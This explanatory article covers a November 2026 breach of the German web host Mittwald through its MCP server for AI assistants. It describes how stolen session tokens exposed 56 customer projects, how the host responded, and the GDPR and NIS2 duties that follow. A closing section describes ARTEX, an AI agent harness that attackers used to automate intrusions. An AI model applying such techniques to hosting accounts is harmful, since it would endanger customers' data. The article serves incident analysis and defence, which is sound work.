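# The November 2026 breach of the German web host Mittwald through its AI assistant connection

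## The web host and its connection for AI assistants

On 7 November 2026 the German web host Mittwald reported that an attacker had broken into 56 customer projects, the units in which it hosts customers' websites. The attacker got in through Mittwald's MCP server, a service that let customers connect AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT to their hosting accounts. Robert Meyer, the managing director, said that the attacker appeared to have used AI tools. Two days later, Martin (2026) noted in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that the only evidence Mittwald had offered for this was the speed of the steps in its logs.

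### Mittwald and its customers

A web host rents out the computers that websites run on, along with their databases and mailboxes. Mittwald CM Service is a web host in Espelkamp, North Rhine-Westphalia, with its own data centre. According to WordCamp Cologne's *Mittwald*, a company profile on a WordPress conference's site, the company has worked for web agencies and freelancers since 2003. Meyer comes from the same trade and wrote the first German documentation for TYPO3, a program for editing websites. TYPO3's *Mittwald CM Service GmbH & Co. KG* traces the company back to that documentation. By 2026, according to WordCamp Mannheim's *Mittwald*, the company also offered "AI hosting", which gives customers access to language models on servers in Germany.

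The person who logs in at Mittwald is often not the website's owner. For example, a bakery pays an agency to build and look after its site, the agency rents the hosting, and the bakery may never deal with Mittwald.

Agencies do this work in mStudio, Mittwald's online platform for managing websites and hosting services. Its basic unit is the project. In *Client Onboarding Automation*, Mittwald's tutorial for freelancers, the freelancer creates a project named after the new client, attaches the client's domain, sets up a mailbox such as an info@ address and requests the certificate that lets browsers encrypt their connection to the site. One project can hold a small firm's whole public presence, including its e-mail. The figure of 56 refers to projects, not agencies or logins, and one login may give access to many projects.

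That arrangement addressed a real problem for agencies, which Basic Thinking (2022), a German technology site, described in an article that reads much like an advertisement for Mittwald. Agencies look after many sites at once, with several employees working on each, and when an employee leaves, the agency should in theory change every password that person knew. Mittwald offered a login that shows all of a user's projects in a tree. The agency gives each person the right to work on particular projects and withdraws it when they leave. The drawback is that anyone who gets hold of an agency owner's access can also get into the projects of the bakery and every other client.

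### The Model Context Protocol

A language model produces text, so a programmer has to connect it to a web host's software before it can change a setting there. Without a common standard, each pairing of assistant and service needs its own connection. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is such a standard. It began as an open-source idea inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, according to GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation*. ERP Today's *Anthropic Set to Donate MCP to New Linux Foundation Agentic AI Foundation* dates its introduction to November 2024 and puts the number of public servers at more than 10,000 about a year later. On 9 December 2025, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* announced the protocol's transfer to a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with its rival OpenAI and the payments company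 Block.

An MCP connection links an AI application to an outside service. The application is the program in which the user types, such as Claude's desktop app or a code editor with a built-in assistant. The standard calls this program the "host", as Modular's *Model Context Protocol* explains, but the term is unrelated to web hosting. The application contains a client, a component the user never sees, which maintains the connection to a server and carries messages between them. The outside service runs the server, which offers a list of actions, called tools, and performs them on request.

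All the interpreting happens on the user's side, where the language model reads the sentence, picks a tool and fills in the details. The server receives a structured request and, according to Mittwald's *MCP Integration*, translates it into calls to the company's API, the interface through which programs control mStudio. Traffic at the MCP server did not have to come from an AI model, because ordinary programs can send such requests too. Mittwald's setup guide recommends one of the two login methods for automated scripts.

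Because the standard is common, Mittwald needed only one server for all assistants. The guide covers seven, including Claude, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. According to Anthropic's *mittwald*, the connection's entry in Claude's directory, a connected assistant could create projects, install applications, edit a domain's address records, and manage databases and mailboxes. It could also manage access, including SSH users and keys, API tokens and the members of an organisation.

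### From a sentence to a subdomain

Suppose an agency employee wants to put an order form for the bakery on a subdomain such as orders.example.de, under a domain the bakery already owns.

The employee first has to connect the assistant, a one-time step that Mittwald's *Getting Started with Claude* estimates at two minutes. The employee picks Mittwald's entry from Claude's directory and clicks to connect, which opens a browser window. There the employee signs in to Mittwald, reviews the permissions the application requests and clicks "Authorize".

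This works through OAuth, a widespread standard that lets one program act for a user at another service without learning the user's password. After the approval, Mittwald's login server issues a code that is valid for about ten minutes. The client exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that represents the employee's approval. A safeguard called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) ensures that only the client that began the login can make the exchange, so nobody else can use an intercepted code. PKCE does not protect an access token that somebody copies later.

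Now the employee types the request in ordinary language. The assistant goes through the server's tools, finds the bakery's project and plans the steps in order. The new address needs an entry in the domain name system (the internet's address book), a setting that ties it to a website, and a certificate.

According to Mittwald's *Getting Started with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT shows a confirmation prompt before any operation that creates or changes something, but not before look-ups. Users can have ChatGPT remember an approval and skip the prompt for similar actions in future. The prompt is part of ChatGPT, so it can only stop requests that pass through ChatGPT.

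Once the employee has agreed, the client sends the first request to Mittwald's MCP server with the token attached. The server turns it into an API call, mStudio makes the change, and the server returns the result to the client. The client sends the remaining requests the same way, and the assistant then reports that the subdomain is ready. On its product page, Mittwald advises customers to check the outcome with another read-only request and to treat the assistant as an operator, not as a process they can leave unattended.

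The server acts with the employee's rights throughout, but the permissions approved at login can narrow them. Mittwald writes each permission as a resource and an action, so "project:read" lets a program look at projects but not change them. None of the examples in the setup guide names a particular client's project, so permission to read projects seems to cover every project the user can see. Cornelißen (2026) likewise reports in *Mittwald*, citing the company's FAQ on the breach, that the attacker could use one user's token to access all the projects open to that user.

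### Passwords, tokens and keys

Cornelißen reports that, according to the same list, the attacker read out session tokens but no passwords. There is little difference between a stolen token and a stolen password while the token still works, though customers may be relieved to hear that no passwords were read out.

Users prove who they are at login with a password. Customers can also switch on a second factor in mStudio, typically a code from a phone, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. After login, the service issues a session token, which the user's program sends with every request so that the service can recognise the user without repeating these checks. The access token in the subdomain example works on the same principle.

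Anyone who copies the token can skip the login, because the token is proof that the rightful user has already passed both checks. Neither a longer password nor a second factor would have helped, since the service requires them only at login.

Unlike passwords, Mittwald's access tokens expire after about an hour, and the customer can revoke them. Mittwald's guide gives this as a reason why a compromised token does limited harm. These limits do help, but a program can send many requests in an hour. The client also usually receives a refresh token, which lasts much longer and is used to get new access tokens as the old ones expire. Mittwald's *OAuth Consent and Refresh Behavior* says the user is meant to see the login page again only if this renewal fails or someone has withdrawn consent. An agency that connected its assistant on a Monday could therefore still have a working connection later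 in the week without logging in again.

An API key, which Mittwald calls an API token, does a similar job for programs that run without anyone at a browser, such as a nightly script. The customer creates the key in mStudio and copies it into the program. In the sample requests in Mittwald's *Introduction and API concepts*, a single line containing the key is the only proof of identity. The keys are long-lived, and the customer has to replace them by hand. Mittwald's guide lists both as disadvantages and recommends OAuth to anyone who can use a browser.

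SSH is a standard way to log in to a remote server and give it commands. Users prove their identity with a password or with a key, a file on their own computer whose counterpart is stored on the server. According to its entry in Claude's directory, the AI connection returned an SSH command for the customer to run rather than opening a session itself, so files and login details stayed on the customer's machine. But it could manage a project's SSH users and keys, as well as API tokens. In principle, somebody with an hour's access could therefore use it to set up lasting access. A host that revokes every session token after a theft still has to look for keys and users that the customer did not create.

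Every connected customer's requests went through the single server, and each request carried a token. The server therefore handled the tokens of many agencies that had only their web host in common.

### Why hosts offered the connection

The front page of Mittwald's developer site, *Deploy your software easily*, labels the company's MCP server "new" but gives no launch date. The server was running by October 2026, when the attacker first tested it.

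Mittwald explained its reasons in its documentation. Older assistants, it wrote, mostly offer suggestions and completions, whereas an agent breaks a goal into steps and carries them out. Its example is a customer who wants to put an application online with daily backups. The assistant creates the project, configures the software the application runs on, sets up a database and a backup schedule, installs the application and reports its address. Without the connection, the customer would have to coordinate those steps by hand.

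The connection appealed to agencies because they manage many projects. Mittwald's *Agency Multi-Project Management* supplies a ready-made prompt for a weekly check, in which the assistant lists all active projects, reviews their members and open invitations, checks whether scheduled jobs have run and reports what needs attention. The report is useful only if the assistant can see every project, so wide access was part of the product. The prompt includes an instruction to begin in read-only mode and change nothing without explicit approval, but that instruction does not limit what the token allows.

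Other hosts were also offering connections to AI assistants. Claude's directory also lists one for Vercel, an American hosting platform, and the Swiss host cyon opened a public beta of its own MCP server on 15 October 2026. PCtipp's *cyon macht Webhosting mit MCP-Server agentenfähig* (2026) explains that AI agents could already produce a complete website in seconds, but its owner then had to export the files, set up a connection to transfer them and configure the certificate. With cyon's server, a user could have an agent design a page for a café and then tell it to publish the page under a new subdomain. cyon planned to give the agent only temporary rights tied to a purpose, and to use the beta to find out which other hosting and maintenance tasks it could sensibly open to AI agents. The attacker first tested the flaw in Mittwald's server six days after cyon's beta began.

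## The intrusion, 21 October to 4 November 2026

Almost everything public about the intrusion comes from Mittwald. Meyer gave the dates in a company blog post on 7 November, three days after the company noticed the attacker, and Mittwald answered customers' questions in its FAQ. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) retells both in English. David, a security engineer, worked from Mittwald's published statements, so this account is a good guide to what the company said but does not independently confirm it. External forensic experts were still helping Mittwald with the analysis when Meyer wrote, so some details may change.

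### From the first test to detection

The attacker first tested a flaw in the MCP server on the evening of Wednesday, 21 October. Mittwald seems to have learned of this only after it had found the attacker and reviewed its records.

From 23 October the attacker behaved much like a new customer on the platform, registering test accounts and using Extensions, Mittwald's add-ons for mStudio. The attacker also tried some simple injection attacks, entering code where a program expects ordinary data, such as a name, in the hope that the program would run it. Public websites receive such attempts all the time, so a few would not have stood out.

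On 27 October the attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. The attacker had known about the flaw for six days by then, so may have prepared in advance. There is no public explanation for the six-day wait.

Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour in one of its systems on 4 November. It locked what David calls the attacker's "first account", which could mean the oldest account or the first one staff found. It then identified the MCP server as the way in and switched it off.

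Accounts differ on how long the intrusion lasted. Martin writes that the attacker went undetected for eight days, the time from the exploitation on 27 October to the discovery on 4 November. *Mittwald gehackt*, a post by the Swiss hosting firm Cyberdine Systems, rounds this to a week. Counting from the first test gives 14 days. Cyberdine's post, published on 6 November, the day before Meyer's timeline, does not mention that test.

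The eight days from 27 October matter more for customers, because Mittwald treats all data from that date onwards as compromised and told anyone who had used the MCP server since then to assume that the attacker had reached their account. The full 14 days better measure how long Mittwald had to notice that something was wrong, since the attacker was already testing the server and trying injections during the first six.

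Mittwald attributes the delay to how well the attacker hid. According to the FAQ, the attacker disguised the preparations with actions that resembled normal use. Meyer wrote, in Martin's translation, that "the attacker disguised his access attempts and carried out various diversionary tactics." Both statements come from Mittwald, which missed the attacker and therefore has some interest in portraying the attacker as skilful.

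The timeline provides some evidence of the disguise. New customers normally open an account and try out add-ons, and a host can't treat every curious customer as an attacker. There is less evidence of the diversions, because Meyer did not identify any in the statement. The injection attempts may have been meant to draw attention away from the MCP server, or they may equally have been failed attempts to find another way in.

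### The PHP2Shell emergency

Meyer pointed out that the first test took place on the evening the IT world was busy with PHP2Shell, a security emergency in PHP. PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers and assembles the pages visitors see. WordPress and TYPO3 are both written in it, so any host that works for web agencies had reason to worry.

The emergency had begun by 20 October, when the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia, took its cloud services offline because of two severe flaws in PHP, according to its *Auswirkungen von PHP-Sicherheitslücken auf die Wikimedia-Cloud-Dienste* (2026). The PHP Foundation considered the flaws so serious that it issued a warning before the official announcement.

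Wikimedia explained that it could not make sure every project on its cloud had installed the update, because the volunteers who run the projects maintain their own software. The projects also share resources, so one vulnerable project could endanger the others. A commercial host has a similar problem when its customers maintain their own software.

The emergency in Germany peaked on 21 October, when the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued a formal warning. Deutschlandfunk's *Weltweite Sicherheitslücke* (2026) reported that day that, according to the BSI, criminals could use the weakness to take complete control of a website, copy databases and customer data, and misuse the server for further attacks. Authorities, universities and hospitals took their sites offline as a precaution, including the states of Hesse, Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg, the city of Mainz and Freiburg's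 university hospital.

Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *„Millionen“ Hacker-Versuche*, a news agency report from the morning of 22 October, cites figures on attempts to exploit the flaws from Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare. Cloudflare had seen a few thousand attempts in the ten hours before the official announcement. The number had reached hundreds of thousands two hours after the announcement, and millions worldwide by the time of the report. Some prominent sites in North Rhine-Westphalia, Mittwald's home state, were still unreachable that morning, though many sites elsewhere in Germany had come back.

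No published evidence shows that the attacker chose that evening because everyone's attention was elsewhere. Meyer noted the coincidence, and his remark about diversions could be read as suggesting a plan, but he is not quoted as saying that PHP2Shell was one of those diversions.

The later dates fit less well with the idea that the attacker used the emergency as cover. The obvious time to break in was that night or the next day, but the attacker waited until 27 October, when the first rush was over. The timing doesn't rule the idea out, because the work on PHP was far from finished by then. According to Deutschlandfunk's *CDU-Politiker Henrichmann warnt vor neuer Dimension der Cyberbedrohung* (2026), experts expected it to take months to secure all the affected systems. Staff at a web host could still have been tired and distracted a week later.

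The emergency could also have helped the attacker even if the attacker had not planned it. Automated attacks were hitting websites everywhere, so one odd request to a different service was easy to overlook.

### Session tokens and the 56 projects

The MCP server held session tokens for customers who had used it, and the attacker read them. According to Mittwald's FAQ, the attacker read no passwords. The attacker did not need any, because a token represents a completed login. Customers who had never connected an AI assistant had no token on the server, and Mittwald counts only users of the MCP server as affected.

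Each token carried its user's rights in mStudio, so it gave access to every project that user could reach. That could include the bakery's project, even if the bakery had never heard of the MCP server and the agency's employee had used the assistant only for another client.

For the same reason, the 56 compromised projects could belong to fewer than 56 customers. If the attacker used the tokens of an agency owner with 40 projects, a freelancer with 15, and a small firm with a single website, three tokens would account for all 56 projects. Each project could also belong to a different customer. Mittwald's published count does not distinguish between these cases.

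More than 56 customers could have had a token stolen. Two colleagues at an agency may share the same projects, so their two tokens would lead to one set of websites. The attacker may also have read tokens without using them. Mittwald said it was e-mailing each affected customer, but neither David nor Cornelißen says how many e-mails there were.

The figure also does not measure how many people's data was at risk. A project can be anything from a three-page brochure site with no personal data beyond the owner's phone number to an online shop with years of orders and the owner's email correspondence with customers and suppliers.

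By 6 November, two days after the discovery, Mittwald had forensically examined the 56 compromised projects and the MCP server. Repeated scans found no other compromised projects and no current activity by the attacker, and Cornelißen gave the same count a week later. The count is probably right for projects where the attacker left clear traces. It is less certain for projects the attacker only viewed, because a request with a stolen token can closely resemble one from the rightful user. Neither David nor Cornelißen reports how Mittwald distinguished the attacker's requests from legitimate ones.

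The statement about passwords concerns only what the attacker read out through the flaw, but hosting projects often contain passwords of their own. WordPress, for example, normally keeps its database password in readable form in a configuration file, because it needs the password to fetch the site's content. Someone who opened the bakery's files could have found it there. Mittwald evidently saw this risk. In its FAQ, according to Cornelißen, it told users of the server to change any login details stored in their projects, including those for databases, mail accounts and outside services.

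### What Mittwald told only the affected customers

A stranger with access to the bakery's database could have seen its customers' names, addresses and orders. If the stranger also copied the database, they still have that data, even if the token is revoked.

The public accounts differ slightly on whether anyone retrieved customer data. Cyberdine wrote on 6 November that some of the projects showed traces of someone retrieving files, databases or mailboxes. It added that Mittwald was informing those customers personally and had temporarily taken their projects offline. Drawing on the FAQ a week later, Cornelißen wrote only that Mittwald tells affected customers personally whether such retrieval took place.

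Cyberdine's version is more informative, but it comes from another hosting company that was summarising Mittwald's notices at an early stage. The two versions are compatible, and it seems likely that the attacker retrieved data from at least some projects. Only Mittwald and the affected customers would know how many projects were involved and what kind of data was taken.

It makes sense to tell customers these details privately, because an agency needs to know exactly what happened in each of its projects and would probably not want its host to publish a list of clients whose mail the attacker may have read. But Mittwald could have published a total without naming anyone. The figure of 56 doesn't show whether the attacker copied mailboxes from two projects or from fifty, and that difference matters a lot.

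Mittwald said publicly that it had found no sign of customer data published online and was continuing to check. Data could still have left the company, since someone who copied a database could keep it, sell it privately or use the login details in it without posting it online.

### The undisclosed flaw

Mittwald has confirmed that the attacker used a flaw in its MCP server to read tokens, but it has not said what the flaw was. Martin reported on 9 November that it was unclear whether the mistake was in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries. Cornelißen still described the question as open on 13 November.

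A library is ready-made code that programmers include in their own software. An MCP library might handle messages to and from the AI application, while the company running the server writes the code that carries out the requests in its own systems.

If the mistake was in Mittwald's own code, it affected only Mittwald and its customers, and other companies could draw only a general lesson from it. A mistake in a shared library would be more serious, because other MCP servers that use the library might have the same flaw, and their operators would need to install a fix.

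Mittwald's silence does not indicate whether the flaw was in shared code or was the company's own mistake. Companies often withhold the details of a flaw in shared code until its maintainers have fixed it, so that other attackers can't use them. But a company that made the mistake itself may also want to finish its analysis before describing the mistake publicly, and Mittwald was still restoring its services in early November.

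The attacker's identity is also unknown, and Mittwald has not publicly named a person or group. Meyer writes of "the attacker" and Martin of "hackers", but neither wording is evidence of how many people took part. The number of accounts would not show this either, because a person can register several accounts or share one with others.

Meyer promised a detailed account for the week beginning 9 November, once the analysis and recovery were complete. It was still outstanding on 13 November, according to Cornelißen, and none appears to have followed by early December.

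## Shutdown, disclosure and duties to customers, 4 to 11 November 2026

On Wednesday, 4 November, Mittwald began by locking one account and switching off the MCP server. Customers' websites stayed online, and most customers would have noticed nothing unless they used an AI assistant. The wider closures followed the next day.

### Closing and reopening the platform

Switching off the MCP server stopped the attacker from reading more tokens there, but the tokens already copied were still a danger. Mittwald revoked all of them, though neither David nor Cornelißen says when. Cyberdine Systems described them as invalid by 6 November. If Mittwald revoked them only on 5 November, the attacker may have been able to keep using them for some hours after the server was off.

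On 5 November Mittwald blocked the projects in which it had found traces of the attacker and closed much of the platform to everyone else. Customers could no longer log in to mStudio or reach their projects by SSH, and according to Cyberdine, Mittwald also cut open SSH connections. It blocked the programming interfaces and, according to Cornelißen, Extensions and orders. David reports that it also stopped accepting new accounts, which made sense because the attacker had repeatedly registered accounts. On the same day Mittwald brought in the outside forensic experts and informed the authorities.

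Agencies could not log in to change their clients' shops, but the shops kept selling. If Mittwald had blocked a client's project, that client's site was offline.

Mittwald had examined the 56 projects by Friday, 6 November. It reopened mStudio and SSH on Saturday, three days after the discovery. The MCP server stayed offline, as did some websites Mittwald had blocked as a precaution.

Mittwald reopened mStudio before the analysis was complete. This carried some risk, but customers had to check their accounts for keys and users they didn't recognise, and they could hardly do that without access.

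### What was public before Meyer's post

Cyberdine reported the breach in an article dated 6 November, a day before Meyer's blog post. It said that the attackers got in through the MCP server on 27 October and stole tokens, and that the break-in was discovered on 4 November. It also described the closures and passed on Mittwald's advice to customers. Cyberdine attributes several of these points to Mittwald but does not say where the company published them.

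Cyberdine's article does not give the number of projects or mention the attacker's use of AI tools, both of which appear in Meyer's post. These omissions suggest that the text reflects what was known on 6 November and was not updated later. Customers therefore had the most useful information, including what to check, at least a day before the post that brought the case to international attention.

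Meyer wrote that the company had "informed the relevant authorities" (Martin's translation) but did not name them. Mittwald was more specific after an earlier incident, which heise online's *Sicherheitsvorfall* reported in 2018 or earlier. Mittwald said it had immediately reported that incident to the data protection authority. It also took its customer centre offline and emailed all customers to ask them to reset their passwords.

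### What each measure achieves

A service that revokes a token stops accepting it, so the attacker can no longer use their copy and the rightful user has to log in again. Revocation must also cover refresh tokens to be effective.

API keys needed separate treatment because they work without a login session. An attacker inside an account could have created a key or found one stored in a project's files. Mittwald could not easily tell a malicious key from one that an agency had set up for its nightly backup, so it blocked API keys as a precaution. Legitimate scripts that relied on those keys also stopped working.

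Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026) describes similar work at OPSShield, which makes security software for web hosts and discovered its own breach in the same week. OPSShield reset all sessions on its billing portal, replaced every SSH key and password on its servers, and began issuing customers new licence keys so that any old ones the attacker held would stop working.

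Only the customer can properly check for SSH users that the attacker may have added, because the host cannot distinguish them from legitimate users, such as a freelancer hired by an agency.

A breach at the German far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) illustrates the danger of missing malicious code after an intrusion. According to Help Net Security's *345,000 email addresses stolen in cyberattack on Germany's far-right party AfD* (2026), the party's IT provider noticed and stopped an intrusion on 9 September. The hackers told the journalist Lilith Wittmann that they returned on 14 September, using malicious code that nobody had found, and copied more data. Neither the party nor the authorities have confirmed this account.

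Mittwald had no control over passwords for outside services. If the bakery's shop stores the login details for a newsletter service and a payment company, an attacker who copied them could use them at those companies without accessing Mittwald's systems again. The agency has to change them at each service and then enter the new ones in the shop, which otherwise loses its connection. It makes sense to look for unknown SSH users first, because an intruder who still has access to the files can read the new passwords.

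### Advice to customers

For customers who had used the MCP server after 27 October, and so had to assume a compromise, Cornelißen lists the steps in Mittwald's FAQ:

- Change the mStudio password and switch on the second factor.
- Check the API keys, project tokens and SSH keys in every project, and delete unknown entries. Look especially for SSH users nobody at the agency created.
- Renew stored login details for databases, mail accounts and outside services.
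- Tell everyone else who uses the projects.

The first step helps customers who reuse passwords. The attacker read no mStudio passwords through the flaw, but could have found a reused one in a project's files and tried it at the mStudio login. A second factor helps against that, though it does not stop a stolen token. From 7 November Mittwald also offered passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key on the user's device. A passkey works only on the genuine website, so a user can't give it away on a fake login page. This is useful after a breach in which someone may have read business e-mails, since real correspondence makes fake messages more convincing.

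For the last step, Mittwald gave agencies template texts to send to their clients. A client like the bakery depends on its agency to tell it about the breach.

Mittwald said customers who had never set up the MCP server did not need to do anything, though it recommended the second factor to them as well. This advice is sound for customers who manage their projects alone. But an agency employee who never used an AI assistant might share projects with a colleague who did, and would need to hear from that colleague.

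Cornelißen's summary leaves out customers who had connected an assistant in the summer but had not used it since. The attacker could have read their tokens only if the server still held them, and Mittwald has not explained how long it kept tokens. It would be sensible for these customers to go through the same steps, which are not much work for a small account.

Mittwald's documentation page *Review Account Sessions and Security* already had a prompt that customers could give an AI assistant to list an account's active sessions and flag unusual places, devices or times. The customer then decided which sessions to revoke. With the MCP server off, customers had to check their sessions another way.

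### Controllers and processors

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, assigns different duties to controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions.

The bakery is the controller of the data in its customers' orders. A host that stores that data is a processor even if its staff never look at it, and German hosts' contracts reflect this. TrafficPlex's *Vertrag zur Auftragsdatenverarbeitung* (2025), a model contract from a host in Bremen, classes ordinary web hosting and e-mail as processing for the customer.

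Mittwald is the bakery's direct processor if the bakery rents the hosting itself. If an agency rents the hosting and looks after the bakery's site, Mittwald would usually be a sub-processor, which is a processor working for another processor. Under visuax's *Auftragsverarbeitungsvertrag* (2025), a service provider's contract, the provider is likewise a sub-processor when its customer is an agency that is itself a processor for its clients, but not when the customer owns the shop.

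The same company can have several roles. The agency is the controller for its own website and client list. Mittwald is the controller for its customers' names and contact details, which it needs to run their accounts.

The GDPR requires a processor that becomes aware of a breach to tell the controller without undue delay, but it doesn't set a number of hours. Mittwald's *Datenschutzvereinbarung zu Software as a Service (SaaS) im Auftrag*, its processing agreement for software services, requires the company to inform the customer without delay even of a suspected breach. Once there is good reason to believe that a breach occurred, Mittwald must describe its time, nature and extent, its probable consequences and the measures taken. Where possible, it must also give the approximate number of people and records involved. Under the agreement, the customer is responsible for reporting the breach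 to the data protection authority. Mittwald's hosting contract may use different wording, but the GDPR's duties apply to hosting too.

The companies involved need each other's information to work out the required numbers. Mittwald can see from its logs that someone opened a database, but it may not know whether that database holds twelve cake orders or 12,000 customer accounts, so the agency or the bakery has to count them.

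### The 72-hour deadline

A controller must report a breach to its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It can skip the report only if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Private companies in Germany normally report to the authority in their own state. A bakery in Bavaria that is a Mittwald customer would report to the Bavarian authority, even though Mittwald is in North Rhine-Westphalia.

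The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its guidance that a controller counts as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may investigate briefly to find out. If the breach happened at a processor, the controller becomes aware when the processor informs it. A 2017 draft by the Board's predecessor was stricter and treated the controller as aware as soon as the processor was. Under that draft, the bakery's deadline could have passed before anyone told it about the breach.

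Mittwald has not published the times of its e-mails to customers, so this example assumes them. Mittwald writes to the agency at 10 a.m. on Friday, 6 November, to say that someone has accessed two projects, the bakery's shop and the agency's own website. The agency spends Friday checking its accounts and tells the bakery at 3 p.m. on Monday.

| Party and data | Role | Becomes aware | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
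| Mittwald, its own customers' account data | Controller | Wednesday, 4 November | Report to the authority by Saturday, 7 November |
| Mittwald, the bakery's orders | Sub-processor | Wednesday, 4 November | Tell the agency without undue delay |
| Agency, its own website's data | Controller | Friday, 6 November, 10 a.m. | Report to the authority by Monday, 9 November, 10 a.m. |
| Agency, the bakery's orders | Processor | Friday, 6 November, 10 a.m. | Tell the bakery without undue delay |
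| Bakery, its orders | Controller | Monday, 9 November, 3 p.m. | Report to the authority by Thursday, 12 November, 3 p.m. |

The first two rows assume that Mittwald knew on the day of discovery that the attacker had reached personal data. It may have learned this later, which would make its own deadline later too. David dates Mittwald's notice to the authorities to 5 November, which is within 72 hours even when counted from the discovery.

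Because the 72 hours include the weekend, the agency's own deadline in this example expires on Monday morning, before it has written to the bakery. The agency also owes the bakery prompt notice, and an authority might well ask why it waited until Monday afternoon.

A harder case is an agency that had received no e-mail but read the FAQ on Saturday. Mittwald advised it to assume a compromise if it had used the MCP server in early November. That advice seems reason enough to start investigating at once, but perhaps not enough to make the agency reasonably certain that someone had accessed personal data. A bakery that had only read in the news about 56 unnamed projects would be even less certain.

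The AfD case shows how much can depend on when the counting starts. The party said that the scale of the attack had become apparent on 19 October, and according to Wittmann, the Berlin data protection commissioner received its report the following evening. That was quick counted from 19 October, but the provider had noticed the intrusion in September, so the question is when the party knew that personal data was involved.

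The GDPR lets controllers report in stages, so they don't have to wait for complete information. A controller that misses the 72-hour deadline has to explain the delay. The GDPR also counts unauthorised access as a breach, so the bakery would not need proof that the attacker had copied the orders. Even if the bakery decides that the risk is too small to require a report, it has to keep a record of the breach.

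### When to tell the people affected

The bakery must also inform its own customers if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, which is a higher threshold than the one for reporting to the authority. It must do so without undue delay, but the law sets no deadline in hours.

The contents of the project therefore matter more than the method of the break-in. A brochure site without customer data would probably require neither a report nor a notice. A list of cake orders with names and addresses probably warrants a report, but may not be high risk. The case for telling people would be much stronger if the bakery's mailbox also contained job applications with bank details, or if the shop's database contained poorly protected passwords.

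The notice has to explain in plain language what happened, what the consequences may be and what the bakery is doing about it. It should also name a contact. The bakery does not have to send individual notices if encryption makes the data unreadable to the attacker, or if later measures make the high risk unlikely to materialise. Revoking a token would rarely be enough. If writing to everyone would take disproportionate effort, the bakery can make a public announcement instead.

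### Reports under Germany's NIS2 law

NIS2 is an EU directive on the cybersecurity of important services. Germany's law implementing it took effect on 6 December 2025. The law concerns the security of the service itself, so incident reports under it go to the BSI, the federal IT security office, in addition to any report about personal data.

The law does not list web hosts as a category, but it probably applies to a company like Mittwald. It covers cloud computing providers with at least 50 employees, or with annual turnover and a balance sheet total each above €10 million. Mittwald advertises virtual servers and container hosting, which fit the definition of cloud computing fairly well because they let customers rent computing capacity as they need it. The law also covers companies of any size that run the domain name system for others. Hosts commonly do this for their customers' domains,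 and Mittwald's AI connection could edit domain records. Mittwald has not said publicly how it classifies itself.

Companies covered by this law must report significant incidents. For cloud providers, an EU regulation of 2024 counts an incident as significant if a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality of data connected with the service. If Mittwald counts as a cloud provider under the regulation, the theft of the tokens would very likely qualify, even though most customers' websites never went down.

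The company must submit a first report within 24 hours of becoming aware of the significant incident, stating whether it suspects a malicious act. A fuller report with an initial assessment is due within 72 hours of becoming aware. Counted from the discovery on 4 November, these deadlines fell on 5 and 7 November. David dates the notice to the authorities to 5 November, the first deadline, but Mittwald has not said whether the BSI was among the recipients.

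A final report is due one month after the 72-hour report, which would be 7 December if Mittwald sent the 72-hour report on the last possible day. If the incident is still going on, the company sends a progress report first. These reports go to the BSI, and the law does not require the company to publish them, so the lack of a public postmortem in early December does not mean Mittwald failed to report.

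Cloud providers must also tell customers who may be affected by a significant cyber threat how to protect themselves. Mittwald's FAQ and e-mails gave such advice. A small bakery and many web agencies would normally fall outside the NIS2 law, but their duties under the GDPR do not depend on their size.

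## The claim that the attacker used AI

Meyer's only published reason for thinking that the attacker used AI is how fast the attacker moved through Mittwald's systems, as recorded in the company's logs. In some cases, according to Meyer, "only seconds passed between steps that would take significantly longer for a human attacker" (Martin's translation). Neither Martin nor David reports which steps Meyer meant or how many there were.

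Martin asked Mittwald to distinguish signs of AI tools from those of conventional scripts, which also work faster than a person. The company did not immediately respond. His article appeared on the Monday after a weekend of recovery work at Mittwald, so the lack of a reply doesn't mean the company had no answer. It may have been saving better evidence for its detailed account. Without that account, outsiders can judge the claim only by the attack's speed.

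It is also unclear what Meyer meant by AI tools. An attacker could ask a chatbot to help find a flaw, or have it write a script and then run the script without any AI. They could also hand the work to an AI agent, a language model that chooses each step itself and carries it out through other software. The time between steps can help detect only the use of an agent, because a script runs equally fast whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

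### The case for AI

By autumn 2026 such agents were easy to get. The best known was ARTEX. A developer called Autumn-27 published it on GitHub on 26 July for authorised security testing. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) explains that the operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. ARTEX contains no language model of its own. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes it as a "harness", software that gives a model tools, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides the work among several agents.

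Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks. The developer withdrew the code in October, but by then GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers were using ARTEX to automate intrusions "at machine speed", according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The FBI said they had been doing so since at least August, two months before the first test of Mittwald's server.

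The speed Meyer described is normal for these tools. Google's researchers saw ARTEX produce 27 events in 23 seconds, according to iTnews. In a case Microsoft described, an agent went from searching for leaked login details to stealing data in five minutes.

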